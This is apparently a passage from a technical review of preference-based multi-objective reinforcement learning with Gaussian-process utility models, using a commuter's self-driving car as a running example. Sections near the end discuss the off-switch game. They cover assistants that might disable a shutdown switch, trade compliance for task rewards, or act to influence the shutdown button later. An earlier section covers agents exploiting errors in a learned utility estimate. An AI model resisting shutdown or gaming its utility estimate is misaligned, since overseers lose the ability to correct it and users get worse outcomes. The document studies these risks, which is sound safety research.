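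The experiment doesn't test whether a user with a non-linear utility would be better off with an agent trained on non-linear utilities. That would require comparing both types of agent on the same non-linear utilities. Malerba and Mannion think this can't be done rigorously by giving an agent approximations of utilities from another family. But one could run the linear agent with many different weights and keep the policy whose outcomes have the highest utility for the user. If that policy did as well as the dual threshold agent, the user would have gained nothing from the more difficult non-linear training.

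### Describing any utility to one agent

Malerba and Mannion's agents can only accept utilities from the family they were trained on. A utility estimated with a Gaussian process may not belong to any such family, so a more general agent needs a different representation of the utility. Deschamps and colleagues propose one for users whose preferences change over time, such as a commuter who cares less about comfort when an emergency comes up.

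Their method first scales every objective from 0 to 1 and divides each one into r equal intervals. This gives a grid of rᵈ cells for d objectives, and the method records the average utility in each cell. For example, if the utility is speed times comfort and r is 3, the grid has nine cells. The average is 0.03 in the cell with the lowest speed and comfort, 0.25 in the middle cell, and 0.69 in the cell with the highest speed and comfort.

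The agent could take these numbers as an input, but there would be too many of them as r or the number of objectives grows. Six objectives need 729 cells when r is 3 and a million when r is 10. Deschamps and colleagues therefore use the numbers as a soft mask. In each hidden layer of the policy network, they multiply each of the first rᵈ connection weights by the number for one cell. A value near 0 almost switches a connection off, while a value of 1 leaves it unchanged. The remaining connections stay fully active for every utility. Similar utilities have similar masks, so they use similar parts of the network, and what the agent learns for one can help with another.

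With the mask, the number of cells still grows exponentially with the number of objectives, but a network layer has room for many cells. A layer with 64 inputs and 64 outputs has 4,096 connections, which is enough for 64 intervals per objective with two objectives, 16 with three, and only 4 with six. With so few intervals, the mask can't represent the exact position of a threshold.

Deschamps and colleagues added the mask to EUPG and trained the agent on a sequence of random non-linear utilities. They then tested it on up to 100 other utilities. On all but the simplest task, they also tried two general techniques to keep a network from forgetting what it has learned.

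| Task | Objectives | EUPG | EUPG with mask | Best of the other two techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep sea treasure | 2 | 0.420 | 0.460 | Not tested |
| Four rooms | 3 | 0.514 | 0.768 | 0.638 |
| Minecart | 3 | 0.832 | 0.871 | 0.839 |
| Fruit tree | 6 | 0.269 | 0.270 | 0.380 |

The mask clearly helped in the four-room world and helped a little in two other tasks. Some of the gain over plain EUPG is expected, because plain EUPG has no input that describes the utility. It can adapt to a change in utility only by retraining, while the mask changes the agent's behaviour immediately.

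In the fruit tree task, the agent chooses left or right at each branch until it reaches a fruit with six nutritional scores. All the agents settled on a policy for the first utility and hardly changed it afterwards. Deschamps and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of exploring the tree and to the coarse utility functions. They think one of the other techniques did better because it improved exploration, since simpler measures that encourage exploration had a similar effect. The task doesn't show whether a mask with six objectives is too coarse, because none of the agents learned enough to use a finer one.

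### Several timescales at once

To use any of these methods, we need to know whether the utility applies to single runs or to averages. Mertens and colleagues argue that in some problems the utility is simultaneously non-linear at every step, over each run and over many runs. In their example of workers exposed to toxic substances, a large dose in one day can cause immediate harm, a moderate dose every day can cause harm within a month, and small doses can add up to harm over years.

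Three employees share three tasks, and the company can change who does which task every day. An employee's daily dose is (1 − skill) × toxicity, plus random variation. Without that variation, the doses are as follows.

| | Task 1 (toxicity 70) | Task 2 (toxicity 25) | Task 3 (toxicity 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 (skill 0.75) | 17.5 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| Employee 2 (skill 0.6) | 28 | 10 | 4 |
| Employee 3 (skill 0.2) | 56 | 20 | 8 |

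The utility functions are S-shaped, with thresholds at a dose of 25 per day and 400 per 30-day month. These thresholds conflict because only employee 1 can do task 1 without exceeding the daily threshold, but doing it every day adds up to 525 in a month. Rotating the tasks lowers that total but puts someone else over the daily threshold. Even if the company ignored the daily threshold, it couldn't keep everyone below 400 a month, because a rotation that gives all three employees the same dose gives them about 406 each.

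Mertens and colleagues trained a policy for each criterion, using a different algorithm each time, and one for all three combined:

- **Daily utility:** the policy mostly kept the employees on the tasks that suited their skills.
- **ESR, with monthly utility:** it rotated the tasks so that everyone's monthly dose was near 400, and sometimes exceeded the daily threshold.
- **SER, with utility applied to average monthly doses:** it kept employees 1 and 2 below the threshold and "sacrificed" employee 3.
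- **All three combined:** it gave employee 3 the most toxic task even more often than the SER policy did.

The authors conclude that the criteria lead to different policies. But the difference between the ESR and SER policies seems to come mostly from the learning algorithms. If D is an employee's monthly dose, their monthly utility is

1 / (1 + exp(0.02 × (D − 400))),

and the total is the sum over the three employees. If all three have a dose of exactly 400, the total is 1.5. If employee 3 does task 1 every day, employee 1 does task 2 and employee 2 does task 3, the total is about 1.98 without the random variation. The doses are then so far from 400 that the variation would make little difference, so this schedule is better under ESR as well as SER. EUPG probably settled on the balanced schedule because it failed to find a better one.

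The combined result, which Mertens and colleagues get by multiplying the average daily utility, the ESR utility and the SER utility, has a similar problem. Without the random variation, the schedule that gives employee 3 task 1 every day scores about 7.9, and the schedule that keeps everyone on the task that suits their skill scores about 10.9. The higher-scoring schedule still gives employee 1 a monthly dose of 525, so even the best policy for a given utility function can be unacceptable. As Mertens and colleagues say, the company needs more employees or better protection.

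The conflict between the daily and monthly thresholds is therefore stronger support for their argument than the policies they trained. A method for this kind of problem would have to optimise all the timescales together. AETDICE could do part of this, because it allows one utility for each run and another for the averages. The daily utility could be an extra objective that adds up over the month. But AETDICE requires the utility of the averages to be concave, which an S-shaped curve is not.

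## Acting on an estimate that may be wrong

Training an agent or picking a policy requires a way to rank policies, but a Gaussian process gives a distribution over utility functions rather than a single one. The designer has to decide how the agent should act on that distribution and when it should ask the user for more comparisons.

### Mean, random draw or penalty

Suppose the commuter has often compared her usual policy with others, so its utility has a posterior mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of only 0.1. A new policy has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.8, and the two utilities are independent under the posterior. The car could choose between them in several ways:

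- **Maximise the posterior mean.** The new policy wins by 1.2 to 1.0.
- **Maximise a random draw.** The car draws one utility function from the posterior and treats it as the truth. The new policy wins in about 60% of draws.
- **Penalise uncertainty.** The car subtracts, say, one standard deviation from each mean. The usual policy wins by 0.9 to 0.4.

If the model is right and the car has to choose only once, maximising the mean gives the highest expected utility. A random draw has lower expected utility for that choice, but it leads the car to try uncertain policies and learn from them. This method, called Thompson sampling, selects each policy with a probability equal to the probability that it is the best one. A penalty makes sense if a bad choice would be hard to undo. The designer must set its size, and a large penalty keeps the car on the usual policy however promising the alternatives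 are.

Comparisons reveal only differences in utility, so part of the uncertainty about each policy concerns a level that all policies share. The penalty should therefore apply to the difference in utility between a new policy and a familiar one. Here that difference has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.81, so the familiar policy is still the better choice.

### How optimisation finds the errors

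A policy can have the highest estimated utility because the user likes it or because the model overestimates its utility. The posterior mean already accounts for this if the prior and the error model are right. If either is wrong, searching for the highest estimate tends to find the policies with the largest errors.

Suppose the car has 100 policies whose true utilities are independent draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that it has a noisy score for each policy instead of comparisons, with an error variance of 1. The highest score averages about 3.5. With the right prior, the car halves every score, so it expects a utility of about 1.8 from the highest-scoring policy, which is what it gets on average.

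If the designer set the prior variance to 4, the car would multiply every score by 0.8 and expect a utility of 2.8, but it would still get only 1.8. It would give up a familiar policy with a utility of 2 for one that is usually worse. The average overestimate grows as the car searches more policies, from about 0.7 with 10 policies to 1.1 with 100 and 1.4 with 1,000.

An agent trained on the estimate searches so widely that it can reach outcomes unlike any the user compared, where the estimate depends mostly on the kernel. If the fitted curve declines beyond the range of the data, it would keep the agent from outcomes the user would like even more. A linear term in the kernel has the opposite effect, because it continues a rising trend from the data as far as the agent can go.

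Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a system may generalise badly after deployment if it learns a reward from comparisons once and then trains on it. Their method keeps collecting comparisons while the agent trains, so new ones can cover the behaviour that training produces. It learns a set of linear weights and a policy for each group of similar users, and they tested it on simulated societies.

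Several signs suggest that an agent is exploiting errors in the estimate:

- Its estimated utility keeps rising during training, but the user no longer prefers the newer policies to the older ones.
- The recommended outcome is far from everything she compared, and the answers have hardly reduced the uncertainty there.
- A different length scale or kernel fits her answers about as well but leads to a very different recommendation.

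### Learning about the options and the user together

Roijers and colleagues designed Gaussian-process Utility Thompson Sampling (GUTS) for an agent that has to learn about its options and its user at the same time. Each use of an option, called a pull, produces a slightly random return vector. The agent tries to limit regret, the total utility lost compared with always using the user's favourite option.

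In the 2018 version, each round has the following steps:

1. The agent draws two sets of average vectors for the options from its current beliefs about them.
2. It removes from each set any option that another option dominates.
3. It draws two utility functions from the GP posterior.
4. It finds the best option in the first set under the first utility function, and the best option in the second set under the second.
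5. It considers a question if these are two different options and neither drawn vector dominates the other. The results so far must also show a statistically significant difference between the two options, at the 1% level. If enough pulls have passed since the last question, it asks the user which of the two drawn vectors she prefers.
6. It uses the best option from the first draw and records the result.

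The agent therefore asks only when its uncertainty could affect its choice. In the earlier example, the fast policy had a 22% chance of being better than the gentle one. If the car knows the average results of both, two draws of the utility function rank the policies differently 34% of the time (2 × 0.22 × 0.78). Once the fast policy's chance of being better falls to 2%, this happens only 4% of the time, so the car rarely asks questions, even without a fixed limit on their number.

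The significance test prevents questions about options that the agent can't yet tell apart. The GP has a zero prior mean and a squared exponential kernel, so a utility function drawn from it can slope downwards. Removing dominated options in step 2 stops such a function from leading the agent to an option that looks worse on every objective.

Roijers, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021) present a later version in *Interactive Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits with Gaussian Process Utility Models*. It draws the options' average vectors only once per round but still draws two utility functions. With two sets of vectors, the draws can disagree just because the agent is unsure what the options deliver, and the user can't resolve that uncertainty. On the five-option problem, drawing the vectors once reduced the number of questions without affecting regret.

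### What GUTS achieved with simulated users

As described earlier, the GUTS algorithm learned to use the balanced option on the five-option problem, while a Thompson sampling method limited to linear utilities could not. The team then compared GUTS with Thompson sampling that knew the user's true utility, using random problems with 20 options, two objectives and cubic utility functions. After 500 pulls, the 2018 version of GUTS, when allowed to ask a question at every pull, had 16.9% more regret than the method that knew the true utility.

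The team also made GUTS wait between questions, because real users have other things to do. The table shows its extra regret after 500 pulls, and the number of questions it asked as a share of the number it asked without a wait.

| Wait between questions | Extra regret, 2018 | Questions, 2018 | Extra regret, 2021 | Questions, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pulls | 29.8% | 42.8% | 18.6% | 78.9% |
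| 10 pulls | 36.0% | 25.9% | 25.3% | 64.1% |
| 20 pulls | 41.2% | 14.6% | 38.8% | 45.4% |

Waiting 20 pulls between questions limits the method to at most 23 questions in 500 pulls, which a person could manage. Waiting eliminated a smaller share of the questions in 2021 than in 2018, probably because the newer version asks fewer unnecessary questions even without waiting. The 2021 figures are also more reliable because they average 30 random problems, compared with five in 2018. Without a wait, the newer version had only 5.8% more regret after 1,500 pulls than the method that was given the true utility function.

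Mistakes by the user did little harm until they became large. The utilities ranged from about 1 for the worst option to 5 for the best, and errors of 0.1 and 0.5 gave similar results. With errors of 1.0, GUTS started to use a worse option more often after a series of wrong answers in 3 of the 20 runs in 2018. Two of these runs recovered before the end, and in the third the problem began too late to tell whether it would recover. The same thing happened in many runs in the 2021 test, and the authors concluded that GUTS becomes unstable when answers are too noisy.

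GUTS also did worse with four or six objectives, because there is more of the utility function to learn. It performed well in a test based on organic farming, where the utility was the number of insects in the rarer of two helpful species. All these tests applied the utility function to each option's average vector, so they don't show how GUTS would perform under ESR.

### Planning when to ask

GUTS queries the user whenever its draws lead to different arms and the waiting period has ended. In *Interactively Learning the User's Utility for Best-Arm Identification*, Reymond, Bargiacchi and colleagues (2024) instead plan when to ask questions. Their agent has fixed numbers of pulls and questions, and is judged only on its final recommendation.

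They first tested fixed schedules on 10,000 random problems with two objectives:

| Timing of the questions | Found the best option |
|---|---|
| All at the end | 67.8% |
| All at the start | 72.7% |
| Evenly spaced | 75.1% |
| No questions, utility known | 83.3% |

Asking the user questions at the end is worst because by then the agent has spread its pulls over options that the user would never choose. Questions at the start are about made-up outcomes, but they still help the agent decide which options to study.

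In the planning method, the agent draws an imaginary problem and an imaginary user from its current beliefs before each step, simulates a sequence of pulls and questions, and measures how confident it would be in its final recommendation. It repeats this many times and takes the step with the highest average confidence. On 30 problems, with 100,000 simulations before each step, it found the best option 78.4% of the time. An agent that asked evenly spaced questions did so 74.5% of the time, and one that already knew the utility function did so 85.3% of the time. Planning closed a little over a third of the gap between them and did better than even spacing on every problem.

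These tests used linear utilities. The agent kept a list of 100 possible weightings and updated the probability of each after every answer. Reymond and colleagues suggest using Gaussian processes to extend the method to non-linear utilities. This would probably make the questions more valuable, because the agent would have more to learn, but also slow each simulation.

*Learning a Policy from User Preferences* (Zeng, 2025) describes a method that does not estimate a utility function. In each round of training, the user picks her favourite from the current policies, and the algorithm looks for policies at least about as good on every objective. She can return to an earlier policy if her taste changes, and she makes the final choice herself. In two simulated control tasks, the method tended to be faster than training a full range of policies when the user cared much more about one objective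 than the other. But it can get stuck near a policy that is only locally best.

The users were again artificial, with weights of 0.5 and 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3, or 0.3 and 0.7. Zeng explains that a person would have to keep answering throughout a long training run. He also notes that people learn and change their minds during training, which his artificial users never do.

### Tests with people

In the robot golf study described earlier, the people who taught the robot rated the shots that each model recommended. Other studies with real users test parts of the process.

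In *Preferential Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Drug Discovery* (2025), experts ranked possible drug molecules, and a GP learned a utility from comparisons derived from the rankings. Its inputs were four properties, including how strongly the molecule binds to its target and how long it lasts in the body. In preliminary results, it predicted about 80% of held-out comparisons. This figure may somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because if an expert ranks A above B and B above C, a model that has seen both comparisons can easily predict that A beats C.

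*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tested policies trained on feedback that expert users gave either on pairs of behaviours or through an interactive display of whole groups. After equal time, the policies trained on group feedback earned an average reward of 1,043, compared with 648 for pairs, and did better in seven of ten sessions. The experts found pairs easier to use but rated groups as more efficient and useful. The reward measures success at the task, not how well a policy matched an expert's own trade-offs.

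### Why an uncertain assistant may defer

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon argue that uncertainty gives a machine a reason to leave decisions to a person. They build on a problem that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), in which an assistant has thought of an alternative to the current plan. The assistant can carry out the alternative, do nothing, or defer to the person, who then either allows the alternative or switches the assistant off. Its only aim is to maximise the person's utility, which it has to learn.

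In the version by Benavoli and colleagues, it learns by fitting a GP to her comparisons. Let m be the expected utility gain from the alternative and q the standard deviation of that gain. Let t be the standard deviation of the person's error when she judges the gap. Doing nothing gains 0 and acting at once gains m on average. With r = √(q² + t²), their formula for deferring reduces to

mΦ(m/r) + (q²/r)φ(m/r).

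For example, if m is 0.2 and t is 1, the expected gains are as follows.

| Uncertainty about the gain (q) | Act at once | Defer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.82 |

An assistant that is certain of the user's utility function has nothing to learn from her decision, so deferring to her only adds the risk that she makes a mistake. As the assistant's uncertainty grows, her decision becomes more useful, because she will usually stop a bad plan. If she never makes mistakes, deferring is always at least as good as acting without asking her.

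A model that outputs only a best guess has a q of 0, however uncertain that guess is. In 1,000 simulations by Benavoli and colleagues, each with 30 noisy comparisons, an assistant that used the single most probable utility function never deferred. Assistants that used the Laplace approximation, expectation propagation or the exact posterior did defer, with fairly small differences between them. Having some measure of uncertainty therefore mattered much more than the quality of the approximation.

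Interrupting the user also lowers her utility. In the third row of the table, deferring is worth 0.19 more than acting, so the assistant should defer only if the interruption lowers her utility by less than 0.19. If the interruption lowers it at all, an assistant that is certain of its estimate never defers, even if she makes no mistakes.

The assistant also needs a rule for what to propose. Suppose the person makes no mistakes, and the assistant can propose either a certain gain of 0.1 or an uncertain gain with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If it maximises the chance that she accepts, it proposes the certain gain, which she is sure to accept, over the uncertain one, which she has an 84% chance of accepting. If it maximises expected improvement, it proposes the uncertain gain, which is worth about 1.08 because she can refuse it. Benavoli and colleagues call the first rule "corporate",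 since small improvements keep the person coming back. Another of their rules allows for her errors and favours good plans that she is likely to recognise as good.

### When the user has no single ranking

Their argument also covers people who have several utilities and no settled way to combine them. Suppose the commuter cares about speed and comfort, but the weight she puts on speed changes from day to day, with a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.1. She prefers the gentle policy to the fast one whenever that weight is below 0.5, so she chooses gentle about 69% of the time. But she always prefers gentle to timid, because gentle is better on both objectives.

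A standard probit model would treat the user's changes of mind as mistakes, with the same spread of errors for every pair. But her answers vary only when there is a trade-off, and they vary more when the trade-off is larger. Benavoli and colleagues prove that forcing such a person to choose makes her look error-prone even if she is fully rational. An assistant without uncertainty would then have a reason not to defer to her.

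They recommend letting the user answer that neither option is better. Their model can then learn several utilities at once, each with its own GP, and leave options unranked when those utilities conflict. In one example, 100 such choices were enough to recover the shape of two hidden utilities. Forced comparisons contain less information. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) finds that these comparisons can identify a person's overall utility, but not the separate objectives behind it when those are unknown.

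A person may also decline to choose because two options seem about the same. *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2025) handles that case with a single GP and a threshold below which the user notices no difference. A designer should distinguish between these two reasons for not choosing, because the car can pick either policy if the commuter can't tell them apart, but should offer her both if she is torn between speed and comfort.

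Benavoli and colleagues also argue that some priorities should not be part of a learned utility. If obeying an instruction to shut down added 10 to an assistant's utility and each completed task added 3, four more tasks would outweigh the instruction. They propose that the instruction always come first and that the assistant use the learned utility only to choose among plans that obey it.

### Objections to the safety argument

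The argument depends on the uncertainty being accurate. As the answers accumulate, q shrinks, and in the example above the assistant stops deferring once q falls below about 0.5. That is reasonable if the model is right, but the estimated uncertainty also shrinks when a linear model is fitted to a commuter with curved trade-offs, or when a squared exponential kernel understates uncertainty away from the data. *The Veto Variable* (2026) limits the favourable result to agents with well-founded uncertainty and a correct model of humans, and using a GP doesn't guarantee either.

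*The Off-Switch Game* notes that the person is the assistant's only source of information in the model. If there were others, the assistant might disable the switch, learn what it needs from them and then decide for itself. The game also has only one round. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), which contains an earlier version of the argument, leaves repeated interaction for future work. The December 2025 paper acknowledges that an agent might accept a worse outcome now to influence the shutdown button later.

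Another criticism, from Garber and colleagues, is that the guarantees fail if the person and the assistant have different beliefs about the world. For example, if the commuter stops the fast policy because she wrongly thinks the road is icy, the car could conclude that she dislikes speed. Benavoli and colleagues accept this and leave it for later work. They also respond to the criticism that exact Bayesian learning is too hard to compute, arguing that an approximate estimate of uncertainty is better than none, and their simulations support this. However, *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) points out that GPs scale poorly with the number of dimensions and answers, which makes them less suitable for training large language models.

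Uncertainty may not be the only way to make an assistant accept being switched off. *The Veto Variable* describes Thornley's proposal for agents that have no preference between runs of different lengths, and so have no reason to resist a shutdown even if they are certain of their goals. The incomplete preferences in that proposal are the agent's own, whereas Benavoli and colleagues study the user's.

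If the commuter's car keeps the posterior, it can work out when a question is worth her time, which it couldn't do with a single fitted curve. Keeping the posterior doesn't protect her against a bad prior, so the designer also needs checks that don't rely on the model.

### Checks before deployment

The most direct check is to ask the user to compare the resulting policies. The commuter could take a few drives under the recommended policy and a few under her usual one, without knowing which is which, and say which drives she prefers. *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles* (2025) bases its method on comparisons of this kind, using a GP to learn how much the user likes different settings of the car's controller.

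Real drives can reveal an objective that the designer left out. For example, a passenger will notice if the car follows other vehicles too closely, but no comparison of speed and comfort scores will show this. The simulated robot that saved energy by walking in a crouch, but often fell, was also missing an objective.

What she compares should match the criterion. Under SER, she needs to experience many drives or see a summary of them. Under ESR, the car should also show her the worst days the policy is likely to produce, because an average would hide them.

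The user's answers can test both the policy and the estimate, as long as the system didn't fit the estimate to those answers. Suppose the model gives the recommended policy a 90% chance of winning each of ten new comparisons. If those chances were right and the answers independent, the policy would win five or fewer only about 0.2% of the time. Such a result would be a strong reason to distrust the model, even if it had predicted her earlier answers well.

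If refitting the utility with another reasonable kernel or length scale changes the recommended policy, the user should try the competing policies. If she can't decide between them, the car can offer them all as settings for her to choose from before each drive.
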